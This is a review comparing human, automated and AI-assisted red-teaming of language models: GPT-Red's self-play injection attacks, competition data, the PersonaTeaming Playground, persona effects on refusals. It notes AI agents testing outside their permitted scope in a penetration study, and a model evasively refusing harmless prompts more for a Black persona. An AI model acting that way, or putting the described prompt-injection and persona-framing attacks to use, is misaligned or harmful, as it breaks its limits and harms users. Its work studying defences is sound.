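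The language models that helped label the sessions often gave different labels. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o labelled 881. The final count was 868 out of 19,823. Mulla and colleagues write that a session counted as automated if either model labelled it that way, but that rule would give at least 881. They also call it a majority rule, so it isn't clear how they combined the labels.

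Automated sessions contained far more attempts than manual ones, although the published average for automated sessions is too high. The paper reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual session. At that rate, the 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged only about 72 attempts, which is still nine times the manual average.

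In one automated session, a program trying to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table failed 613 times before a request with a misspelled table name worked. Few people would have kept trying the same idea for that long. By contrast, a person extracted a secret on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game.

#### How fast people solved challenges

People who succeeded by hand were usually faster, with a median solving time of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated approaches. The paper describes manual solvers as about 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of 7.7. It also reports a median of 22 minutes for all users who solved challenges. An overall median can't be higher than the medians of both groups, so the paper must be using more than one measure of time.

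The selection problem is more serious for speed than for success. Someone who solves a challenge in the first minute adds that time to the manual average and never writes a script, so the automated times come disproportionately from challenges that people couldn't solve quickly. The clock also kept running during breaks, so a user who returned the next day to try a script would have a very long solving time.

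Mulla and colleagues suggest that people are faster at creative challenges and programs at systematic searches, but their own times don't clearly support this. People were faster on the systematic challenges by a median of 13 minutes, and solved one of them in 3.9 minutes compared with 25.8 for automation. Automation was faster on challenges that connected the chatbot to other software. The main example is Popcorn, but the text gives it a manual solving time of 167 minutes while the results table shows no manual solutions. The study provides decent evidence that persistent automated searching works, but weak evidence about which tasks suit people.

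### GPT-Red and the human attackers

The gap is much wider in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an AI model trained to attack other models. OpenAI reports that, against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The scenarios involved *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. An agent is an AI system that can act through other software, for example by sending messages or editing files. If the attack works, the agent follows the hidden instructions and might send the user's private files to a stranger.

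#### Training by self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through *self-play*, in which attacking and defending models learn by competing with each other (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching a set of documents. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal and may change either one piece of the material the defender will read or a small set of unimportant files.

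GPT-Red can try draft attacks on the defender and revise them based on the results before submitting a final one. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender encounters a valid attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Training then adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

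As the defenders get better, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. They started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

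#### Who the humans were

OpenAI took the human attacks from a public competition in late 2025 rather than recruiting a new group of people to compete with GPT-Red, and ran GPT-Red in its own replica of the competition's scenarios. Neither the announcement nor the main text of the paper gives the number of people behind the 13% figure, how long they worked, how many attempts they made or what they earned.

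*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' paper on a three-week competition, reports that 464 people competed for a total of $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The paper doesn't report how many hours people spent.

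GPT-5.1 was included only in the last of the competition's three waves and received fewer attack attempts than the other models. GPT-Red was assigned to break GPT-5.1 in every scenario, whereas the human participants saw invented names for the models and could choose what to attack. The humans also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack, a requirement that OpenAI doesn't mention in its announcement.

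#### What the 13% measures

OpenAI describes the 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate. These two measures can differ widely.

Unless OpenAI's replica used a quite different selection of scenarios or stricter scoring, the 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from the competition's successful attacks, keeping at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. The benchmark includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must have come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, so people succeeded in at least 32% of them.

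Replaying stored attacks could lower the human figure further. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If OpenAI also reran stored attacks, some human attacks that worked in the competition would have counted as failures, and the people who wrote them could not have revised them. GPT-Red, however, could test its drafts on the target before submitting an attack.

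This access explains part of the gap. Wallace and colleagues also tested ordinary GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's attack training. It did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and considerably better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models made the same number of test calls, so the training helped too.

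Other tests also support the view that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. After practising on a simulation, it broke into an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. In ten data-theft scenarios, it did about as well as ordinary GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. But neither test included human attackers. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red isn't better than humans in every respect, because people may discover new scenarios or types of attack that it doesn't consider. The comparison with humans couldn't measure this ability, since the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance.

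The success rate also depends heavily on the target model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model in the same scenarios fell below 4%. None of the stored human attacks worked on it, and the one apparent success was a scoring mistake. GPT-Red's 84% success rate was against an older model that hadn't been trained on its attacks.

### How the unit changes the winner

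The competition also shows that the attack success rate for a single model depends heavily on whether it is counted by attempt or by scenario. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded, but people broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results (35%). A company can use the rate per attempt to estimate how often a typical attempt will work, but it needs the rate per scenario to know how many ways into its system a determined crowd can find.

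Comparing people with programs adds further difficulties. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. An appendix compares the participants with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both attacked. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario.

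If all the participants count as one attacker, they easily beat the program, because at least one of them succeeded in every scenario. But only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Whether people beat automation in this data therefore depends on whether they are counted together or individually.

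Pooling gives people an advantage because hundreds of them may try a scenario independently, while the program ran only once. Repeated runs would probably have improved its result. Averaging over participants instead underestimates what a skilled red-teamer can do, because open competitions attract beginners and some people submit many poor attacks, perhaps with a script.

Counting attempts doesn't solve this, because a person may spend ten minutes thinking about one prompt while a program sends hundreds. Prize rules can also change the number of attempts. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, shorter successful prompts earned more points, so people had a reason to keep submitting attacks after they had succeeded.

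An invented example shows how these choices can reverse a result. Five people and one program attack the same ten scenarios. Each person spends 12 minutes and makes four attempts on each scenario, so together they make 200 attempts in ten hours of work. They succeed 15 times across eight scenarios, and no person succeeds twice in the same scenario. The program makes 100 attempts at each scenario and finishes all 1,000 in two hours. It succeeds 30 times across six scenarios.

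| Measure | Five people | One program | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | People |
| Successes per attacker and scenario | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | Program |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | People |
| Scenarios broken per hour of work | 0.8 | 3 | Program |

The table's rows are different measures of the same attacks. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably care most about how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, since one working attack may be enough to cause harm. Someone choosing between hiring another tester and running another program needs to know what each would add for the same money. Crucible's headline comparison uses the measure in the second row, which favours the side that makes more attempts at each challenge.

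### Comparisons with equal budgets

A comparison of human and automated attackers can equalise queries, time or cost, and the choice affects which side has the advantage. An equal number of queries favours people, who can think for as long as they like between queries. Equal time favours programs, especially if they can run many attacks at once. Equal cost comes closest to the decision an organisation faces, but it depends on wages, computing prices and whether the cost of building the attacker counts. Building GPT-Red took a very large training run, which cost far more than the competition's $40,000 prize fund.

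In the main comparisons since 2024, Nasr and colleagues plotted success against the number of queries, and Wallace and colleagues gave two AI attackers the same number of test calls. Neither study gave people and programs equal time or money. Minutes per successful attack, which Ziegler and colleagues measured, would suit a comparison that did.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of AI attackers and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers therefore forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as target models improve. They also cite an earlier finding that the best AI attackers already matched experienced human attackers.

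However, the study had no human attackers. Its forecast represented a human attacker by a fixed score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Real red-teamers learn new techniques, share them and use AI tools, so their ability doesn't stay fixed while the targets improve. The test may also miss much of what makes a person good at manipulating a model. In the study's results, attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics.

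Further rounds of the competition behind the GPT-Red comparison could test the forecast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In rounds like these, researchers could give people and programs the same scenarios, the same view of the target's responses and the same scoring rules. They could also assign attackers to targets at random instead of letting them choose, which would remove the main weakness of the Crucible comparison. Recording how many scenarios each side had broken after each hour and each dollar spent would show whether one side leads throughout or people lead at first and programs overtake them later.

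## AI suggestions: how practitioners build on them

Comparisons of human and automated red-teaming leave out people who work on an attack with an AI model. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors with an AI tool needed less time per successful attack, but this doesn't show what they did with its suggestions. To study that, Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners use the PersonaTeaming Playground, in a study published in May 2026. Participants often reworked the AI's ideas, and some found an idea useful without putting any of it into a prompt.

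### How the Playground works

The user starts by writing a persona. The researchers provided no template because they wanted to see how people would write personas on their own. One participant described a developer who works on AI safety and likes rock climbing. Another invented a spy who speaks three languages and once posed as an English teacher in Moscow. The user can add instructions about what to emphasise, such as the persona's political beliefs or a particular kind of risk. They then pick seed prompts from a list and choose how many mutations of each to generate.

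The Playground gives a language model the persona and a seed prompt and asks it to rewrite the prompt as that person would think and talk. Deng and colleagues use the same step in a fully automated version of their method, but in the Playground the user reads the rewritten prompts and can change the persona or the instructions before trying again.

Users can also edit any mutation by hand, for example when the target model refuses it. If they get stuck, they can ask for suggestions for the next edit, which are based on the persona. In the paper's illustration, the seed prompt is about making illegal drugs and the persona is a technology worker. The suggestion is to use this person's interest in technology by mentioning modern equipment and automation.

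Participants built on both mutations and suggestions. A mutation is a complete prompt that the user can send straight to the target model, while a suggestion is only an idea for a prompt that the user still has to write.

### Three sessions in a fixed order

All 11 participants evaluated or red-teamed generative AI as part of their current work. The researchers warned them that they might see distressing content and told them they could pause or stop at any time. Each participant then went through the same sequence:

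| Stage | Approximate length | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10 minutes | Rewrote three seed prompts without the Playground |
| Categorical mutation | 10 minutes | Picked risk categories and attack styles from lists, and a model rewrote the prompts |
| Persona-based | 30 minutes | Wrote personas, then read, edited and reworked the results |
| Interview | 10 minutes | Compared the three approaches and discussed whether the tool would suit their work |

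Participants thought aloud during all three working sessions. The categorical session used the method from *Rainbow Teaming*, except that a person, rather than a program, chose the category and style.

The researchers ordered the sessions so that each would prepare participants for the next, and this seems to have worked. One participant, P03, said that seeing what "social engineering" looked like in a mutated prompt helped them understand how to write better mutations. Another, P09, wished the categories had been available during the manual session. But because of this order, what people learned in the earlier sessions, rather than the personas, may explain how well they did in the last one.

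Practice can change how people use AI within a single session. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a study of AdaTest++, a tool that uses a language model to propose test inputs for another AI system. Six practitioners from a technology company used it for 30 minutes each. In the first half they wrote more of the tests themselves, starting from personal experience. One wrote arithmetic questions because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. In the second half they relied more on the AI, apparently because they had become better at telling it what they wanted. Participants in the Playground study may have changed in a similar way, but an average over the whole half hour would not show it.

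Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate practice from fatigue, and they call for a counterbalanced experiment or one that gives different people different methods.

### How much people did

The researchers counted each participant's *workflow actions*, such as rewriting a prompt or writing a persona. The totals were similar, ranging from 15 to 21 per person and averaging 17.2. The table shows the main averages as rates, based on approximate session lengths.

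| Activity | Average per person | Session | Rate per minute | One every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mutations | 4.5 | Manual, 10 minutes | 0.45 | 2.2 minutes |
| Manual mutations | 5.8 | Persona-based, 30 minutes | 0.19 | 5.2 minutes |
| Personas written | 3.9 | Persona-based, 30 minutes | 0.13 | 7.7 minutes |

Once people had AI help, the rate at which they rewrote prompts by hand fell by more than half. They rewrote more prompts on average, but they had three times as long to do it. They were also writing personas, reading what the tool produced and explaining their thoughts. Even counting both manual mutations and personas, they averaged about one action every three minutes, which is still slower than in the manual session.

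Participants who did less manual work may still have made as many attacks, because the tool was writing prompts too. Suppose a participant writes four personas, applies each to three seed prompts and asks for two mutations every time. The tool produces 24 new prompts, though the participant wrote only four personas. The action counts therefore describe how people spent their effort. To compare how many attacks they made with and without the tool, a researcher would have to count every prompt that reached the target model.

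Participants in the persona session had a tool that could rewrite prompts for them, but rewriting prompts by hand was still the most common activity, at about a third of all actions in the study. The amount of manual rewriting varied more than in the manual session, with a standard deviation of 2.8 around an average of 5.8, compared with 1.4 around 4.5. Some participants apparently used the Playground mostly as a source of prompts to edit, while others spent more time on personas.

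### Five uses of a suggestion

The simplest way to use an AI idea is to *adopt* it. In the example of the technology worker, the user would add the modern equipment to the request and change nothing else. People can also adopt a complete mutation. P10 wrote a persona of a product designer, and the tool produced a request for a speech belittling the needs of disabled people, with the designer's workload as the excuse. The target model complied. All the participants, including P10, were surprised by what the tool made of their personas and said they would not have thought of going in those directions.

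A person can also *keep the framing and change the context*. Some of the AI's mutations made the request sound like part of a collaboration. The paper describes participants who saw this framing and then added it to their own prompts, which described situations they had come up with themselves.

Another use is to *transfer the logic* of a suggestion to a new idea. P06 saw a suggestion to emphasize the persona's technical skill, but instead described a researcher who had no technical support and urgently needed to finish some work. The target model eventually complied with a request about explosives. The suggestion didn't mention urgency or a lack of support, but P06 seems to have taken from it the more general idea that someone's working situation can make a request look reasonable.

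Some participants (P05, P06, P09 and P11) *revised the personas* they had written after seeing the AI's output. A suggestion about P06's interest in technology made them realise that the persona could include more about how they used ChatGPT. Such suggestions affect later prompts indirectly, because the tool generates those prompts from the persona.

Finally, people used suggestions only *to get unstuck*. P07 skimmed them without adopting any, but said reading them brought to mind lines of attack they hadn't considered. P01 compared the process to brainstorming about cocktails with an AI without having to follow the recipe. Several participants valued suggestions most for this use.

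These uses can be hard to tell apart. P06's attack could count as a changed context or as a new idea, depending on how much of the original suggestion one thinks survived. A researcher who saw only the finished prompt would probably not guess that a suggestion had played any part. The connection is visible only because P06 was explaining their thinking at the time, and the think-aloud method is most useful in cases like this.

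The paper is less useful for finding out how common each use was. Five participants (P01, P03 and P06 to P08) said that suggestions had led them to contexts the suggestions didn't mention, and four, including P06, revised a persona. These figures count people, so someone who was inspired six times counts the same as someone who mentioned it once. The paper records clicks on suggestions but not how many of those clicks led to each kind of use.

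#### Transferring an idea can also mislead

Participants in the AdaTest++ study transferred ideas in much the same way, but they carried over hypotheses about the target model's weaknesses. One participant was looking for prejudice in a program that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. After finding some failures, they concluded that the program labelled any explanation of a socially stigmatised situation as negative. They then asked the AI for sentences explaining a person's criminal history, which produced eight failures, and applied the same idea to religion.

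The AI wrote 80% of the tests that exposed failures in the sentence-labelling task and nearly two-thirds of those in a second task, which involved a question-answering bot. But people often decided what the AI should look for, so these percentages don't measure its contribution separately from theirs. For example, one participant filled in a prompt template, and the AI supplied sentences that fitted it. Failures found this way were logged as the AI's, although the idea came from the person.

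Transferring a hypothesis is also risky because the AdaTest++ users tended to collect evidence that supported their ideas and overlook evidence against them. Two people who suspected that the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic didn't save the questions it got right. Another asked the AI for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons, which would have helped show whether merely mentioning the group caused the problem.

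This may not matter much to a red-teamer who needs just one harmful response, but it matters more to one who wants to explain why an attack worked. Urgency may be why P06's attack worked, but the model might also have responded to the same request from a researcher with plenty of time. To find out, P06 would have had to remove the urgency and try again.

### What a record of clicks leaves out

A tool can separate some of these uses automatically. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes an AI writing assistant that offers suggestions without waiting for a request. Each suggestion first appears as a small tag beside the text. The tag fades after 15 seconds if the writer keeps typing. Clicking it reveals the suggestion, phrased as a question, and the writer can then discuss it or ask the AI to change the text directly. The researchers call these responses ignoring,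 inspiring and executing.

Sixteen employees of a software company used the assistant for a week on writing of their choice, and the researchers logged how the employees responded to its suggestions. A similar log would be useful in the Playground study, where the examples come from suggestions that participants commented on. If participants had no use for most of the suggestions they saw, those examples would not be typical.

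Still, the writing study's categories can't capture everything that matters in red-teaming. Opening a suggestion counts as "inspiring" in the study's design, even if the writer finds the suggestion useless and closes it. Ignoring a tag also differs from P07's habit of reading suggestions and adopting none, because a writer who ignores a tag hasn't read the suggestion behind it. The writing assistant interrupted people, while the Playground's users asked for help when they wanted it, and people are presumably more likely to read something they asked for.

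*Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of writing, found that a suggestion could lead a writer to a related idea or a counter-argument even if the writer rejected it. Writers also altered suggestions they liked. One agreed with the AI's point about social media but wanted to say how it connects people around the world, and another felt that using the AI's words unchanged was like copying.

These findings make P07's account of the suggestions as a way out of a rut more believable. But if a suggestion can change what people think about next, it may also draw them away from an idea they would have had on their own. Participants can't report ideas they never had, so interviews are likely to reveal more of the benefits of this influence than its drawbacks.

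Rating the AI's suggestions by how often people accept them has the same problem. The suggestions P07 read would score zero, and so would the one that led to P06's successful attack. Comparing the wording of a suggestion with that of the next prompt wouldn't help much either, since P06 kept almost none of the suggestion's wording. A better record would include the prompts before and after the suggestion and a short explanation from the user.

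### Did editing make attacks succeed?

Deng and colleagues also looked for links between what participants did and how well their attacks worked. They report two correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Activity | Correlation with attack success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Further edits to prompts | 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.94 |
| Personas written | −0.68 | −0.91 to −0.14 |

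People who made more edits tended to have more success, and people who wrote more personas tended to have less. There are several reasons to be careful about turning this into advice to edit more and write fewer personas.

With 11 participants, the estimates are very imprecise. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The interval for this share runs from 12% to 88% for edits and from 2% to 83% for personas, so the true relationships could be very strong or very weak.

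The researchers also say they reported only what was robust in their data and treated the rest as qualitative. This is a reasonable way to avoid drawing conclusions from noise, but it tends to exaggerate the results that remain. In a sample of 11, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a modest relationship can meet it only if chance makes the relationship look large. Deng and colleagues regard the numbers as hypotheses for later studies to test.

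#### More edits, more attempts

Participants who edit more prompts have more chances to succeed. In the persona session, a participant one standard deviation above the average made about 8.6 manual mutations, compared with about 3 for a participant one standard deviation below. If every edit had the same chance of working, the first participant could expect nearly three times as many successful attacks from editing, even with no more skill. The success rate per edit would be a fairer test of whether heavy editors wrote better attacks.

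Success could also encourage editing. A practitioner who gets a partial answer from the target model has good reason to keep working on the same prompt, while one whose prompts all fail has good reason to give up on the persona and write another. This would produce both correlations even if the number of personas did not affect success.

#### One half hour for both activities

Editing and persona writing also competed for the same 30 minutes. The published standard deviations show how strongly participants traded editing against other activities. The number of edits in the persona session varied more from person to person (a standard deviation of 2.8) than the total number of actions did (1.8). This is only possible if people who edited more did less of something else. The weakest trade-off that fits these figures is a correlation between edits and all other actions of

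−√(1 − 1.8² ÷ 2.8²) ≈ −0.77

The figure doesn't apply to personas alone, because the other actions include the manual session and clicks on suggestions. But persona writing was the most common of the other activities in the persona session, and it probably accounts for much of the trade-off.

If the correlation between edits and personas was also about −0.77, and writing personas had no effect of its own, the expected correlation between personas and success would be 0.79 × −0.77, or about −0.61. That is close to the −0.68 that Deng and colleagues found, so the two results may be largely the same result. They are certainly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

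The advice to write fewer personas is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Four participants revised their personas after seeing what the AI did with them, and the researchers consider this one of the more promising ways to use the tool. If revising counts as writing a persona, these participants would score higher on the activity associated with less success.

A fairly simple experiment could settle whether writing a new persona is more useful than the edits it replaces. Researchers could randomly assign some practitioners to stay with one persona and others to write four, give everyone the same seed prompts and time, and count every prompt sent. The answer may well depend on the goal, since someone looking for a single failure might do better with one persona, while someone looking for many kinds of failure might need several.

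### The claim of more effective red-teaming

In the study by Deng and colleagues, participants produced successful attacks after reworking the AI's ideas, and they said the tool had taken them in directions they would not have found alone. They broadly agreed that it shouldn't replace human red-teamers, and saw its prompts as a starting point for further work. These observations support a narrower conclusion than the "more effective red-teaming overall" that Deng and colleagues describe, because the study had no comparison group that spent the same half hour working without AI.

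The researchers recruited participants through their own professional network and through people those participants knew, which adds to the uncertainty. These volunteers may be unusually interested in the idea, or unusually polite to the people who built the tool. This is a bigger problem for opinions, such as whether a suggestion was helpful, than for observed behaviour, such as P06 going back to edit a persona. Participants also worked from fixed seed prompts in short sessions, whereas in ordinary work a practitioner may have weeks and has to decide what to test.

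The paper is also inconsistent about who succeeded. P03 has a successful attack in one passage and none in another, though the passages may be using different definitions of success. The correlations are based on only 11 data points, one per person, so the correct figure for P03 could change them noticeably.

#### What studies with control groups found

An older experiment shows one way to compare AI-assisted work with unaided work. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to read a Wikipedia passage and write questions that a question-answering model would get wrong. They randomly assigned 1,931 workers to different versions of the task. Some worked alone, while others could ask an AI assistant for a question and then approve, modify or reject it. Other workers checked that the questions were valid.

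Without the assistant, 1.86% of workers' questions were valid and fooled the model. With suggested questions, between 2.25% and 6.30% did, depending on how the researchers had trained the assistant and chosen its suggestions. Workers spent longer on each question in six of the nine versions with suggested questions, but the time per successful question fell in all nine, from about 81 minutes without the assistant to between 21 and 58 minutes. When the assistant also suggested the answer to ask for, the success rate reached 9.53% in the best version.

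The benefit depended heavily on which questions the assistant offered. In the version that reached 6.30%, the assistant prioritized questions that the target model had already answered badly. When it instead offered the questions it ranked as most probable, success rates were between 2.25% and 3.09%. The higher-scoring version did part of the attack itself, by finding some likely failures before the worker saw them, whereas the Playground's suggestions use the persona to give people something to think about.

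Making a model misread a passage is also a much narrower task than looking for harm, because each question has a correct answer in the text. A red-teamer has to decide whether a response is harmful, and a suggestion might help them find harmful responses without helping them recognise those responses as harmful. Bartolo and colleagues' results show that AI suggestions can make people better at finding a model's mistakes, but they don't show how large the effect would be for the Playground.

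In a more recent experiment from conventional computer security, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people try to break into a computer network with its owner's permission. They paired 40 participants by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI coding agent, and the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. The researchers checked each reported weakness against a record of what the participant had done, and two experts rated its severity.

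Participants with AI produced more valid findings and reached more of the network than those without it, although the highest individual score went to someone who didn't use it. When the AI agent worked alone, it failed to get into any of the internal machines, so the people were contributing something it lacked. But participants with AI also did much more testing outside the area they had permission to attack, even though a person was supervising the agent.

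The study also has a better way of recording how people and AI influence each other. Two experts reviewed 1,131 occasions when a participant stepped in while the agent was working. They noted what the person was trying to do, such as approve a plan, correct an error or supply information, and whether the agent then continued on the same path, added a new one or switched. A study of red-teaming suggestions could instead note whether the *person* continued, branched out or changed direction after each suggestion. That would have recorded P06's change of direction, as well as the suggestions that made no difference.

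## Personas: whose voice an attack takes

The Playground's users began with a persona, so each rewritten prompt sounded as if a particular kind of person was asking. Earlier attack programs such as *Rainbow Teaming* varied the type of harm and the style of the request, but not the person making it.

The same answer may be safe for one person and dangerous for another, so it can matter who is asking. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) gives the example of a red-teamer who poses as someone with a history of eating disorders and asks for dieting advice. Many people could follow that advice safely. This user means no harm, so a team that imagined only hostile attackers would probably never test this case.

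In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that the user's persona strongly affected whether a model gave harmful information, and that some personas led it to interpret dangerous questions more charitably.

The effect extends to harmless requests. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to finish sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user first said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. Only 38 of its 1,743 refusals were outright, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused.

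Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which instructions in African American or Singaporean English nearly eliminated refusals. But those prompts left out the line about the user's identity. Gemma evaded 630 prompts from the self-described Black user, 116 in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no identity given. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from leaving out the identity, although Gemma evaded only 16 prompts in Singaporean English.

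Results for one model may not apply to another. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that some models never refused harmless tasks when the prompt included a Black persona, while others refused 40% of the time.

Researchers are also interested in personas because red teams are often unrepresentative. *STAR* (2024) notes that most red-teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most red-teaming uses English. Personas seem a cheap way to add the missing voices, though those voices have to come from an AI model.

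### Categories, personas and experience

Unlike a risk category, a persona doesn't name a harm, so the rewriting model has to infer how that person would talk, what they might want and what reason they would give for asking. For example, Deng and colleagues wrote a persona of a stay-at-home mother that covered her family, finances and use of parenting forums but didn't mention weapons. The model used it to produce a question from a worried mother about keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions.

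A real person can draw on events that no such description contains. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group that often faces prejudice in hiring and dating. The participants tried to get chatbots to express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes and judged 52 successful.

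One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor built an attack around a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then discusses the interview with a friend. Another participant said that follow-up questions came to mind because they knew the situation firsthand. A persona described only as a "graduate of a regional university" includes none of this knowledge.

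No outsiders took part in the study, so it can't show that they would have done worse. It shows what material insiders drew on, although doing so raised their distress. When insiders used personas, they often told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, whereas in the PersonaTeaming method the persona belongs to the person asking.

### The PersonaTeaming Workflow

The PersonaTeaming Workflow, the fully automated version of Deng and colleagues' method, uses personas alongside the risk categories and attack styles of *RainbowPlus*. A developer can use one fixed persona throughout or have a model generate new ones. Generated personas are either expert red-teamers, with relevant skills and backgrounds, or everyday users, with details such as age, ethnicity, religion, politics and wealth.

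With generated personas, the program works through four steps:

1. A model reads the seed prompt and writes a new persona who should be good at producing harmful variations of it.
2. The judge model scores how well the new persona and the current one each suit the prompt, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. It considers their background, behaviour and skills, and whether they offer an unusual angle.
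3. The program keeps the persona with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it keeps the new one.
4. The mutator model rewrites the prompt in that persona's voice, as in the Playground.

In an invented example, the seed prompt is about tax fraud and the current persona is a retired soldier. The soldier scores 0.3 and a newly generated accountant scores 0.8, so the accountant replaces the soldier. The next prompt is about forged invoices. The accountant and a new persona, a shop owner, both score 0.8, so the shop owner replaces the accountant. Deng and colleagues chose to let the new persona win ties to stop the program from settling on one persona.

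The score only predicts how useful a persona will be. It doesn't account for how the target model responded to that persona's earlier prompts, so the program can switch to an untested persona even when the current one has just succeeded.

### What personas changed

Deng and colleagues compared the methods on six target models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They used the same selection of up to 150 seed prompts from HarmBench for each method. The success rate is the share of attempted attacks that the judge model scored as successful.

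| Method | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| *RainbowPlus* without personas | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Fixed expert: historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Fixed expert: political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| Fixed everyday user: stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Fixed everyday user: yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated everyday users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

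The historical revisionist, a fictional historian who defends controversial views of the past, had the highest success rate, 68% above the baseline. But a fixed persona tends to repeat the same subjects and vocabulary across prompts, which increases word overlap and lowers the diversity score. Generated personas avoid much of this repetition because they keep changing.

The choice between methods depends on how much a team values successful attacks over varied prompts. In 1,000 attempts at these average rates, the historical revisionist would produce about 257 successes, generated experts 223 and generated everyday users 160. Generated experts would thus produce 34 fewer successes than the historical revisionist, but with more varied prompts. Everyday users would produce 63 fewer than experts, with somewhat more varied prompts still. Everyday users beat the baseline by only seven successes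 per 1,000 and did worse than it on both Gemini models.

The loss of diversity with fixed personas may be larger than the table suggests. Deng and colleagues also published separate results for each target model, and for the historical revisionist these average about 0.543, not the 0.580 in the table. The table's averages for the other three fixed personas are also too high, while those for generated personas match the separate results.

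#### Where the extra successes came from

An earlier version of the study, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested only GPT-4o and reported improvements of up to 144%. The largest improvement came from the historical revisionist persona, which raised the attack success rate from 0.11 to 0.28. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same persona raised it only from 0.18 to 0.21.

The GPT-4o test ran for 200 rounds with ten rewritten prompts in each, so it is possible to estimate how the successes were spread.

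| Method, against GPT-4o | Successful prompts | Rounds with any success | Successes per successful round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RainbowPlus* without personas | 220 of 2,000 | 88 of 200 | 2.5 |
| Historical revisionist | 560 of 2,000 | 156 of 200 | 3.6 |
| Generated experts | 460 of 2,000 | 94 of 200 | 4.9 |

Generated experts doubled the number of successful prompts but succeeded in only six more rounds than the baseline. Most of their gain came from finding more working versions of an attack within a round. The historical revisionist persona succeeded in many more rounds, which is more useful to a team that wants to know how many different requests can succeed.

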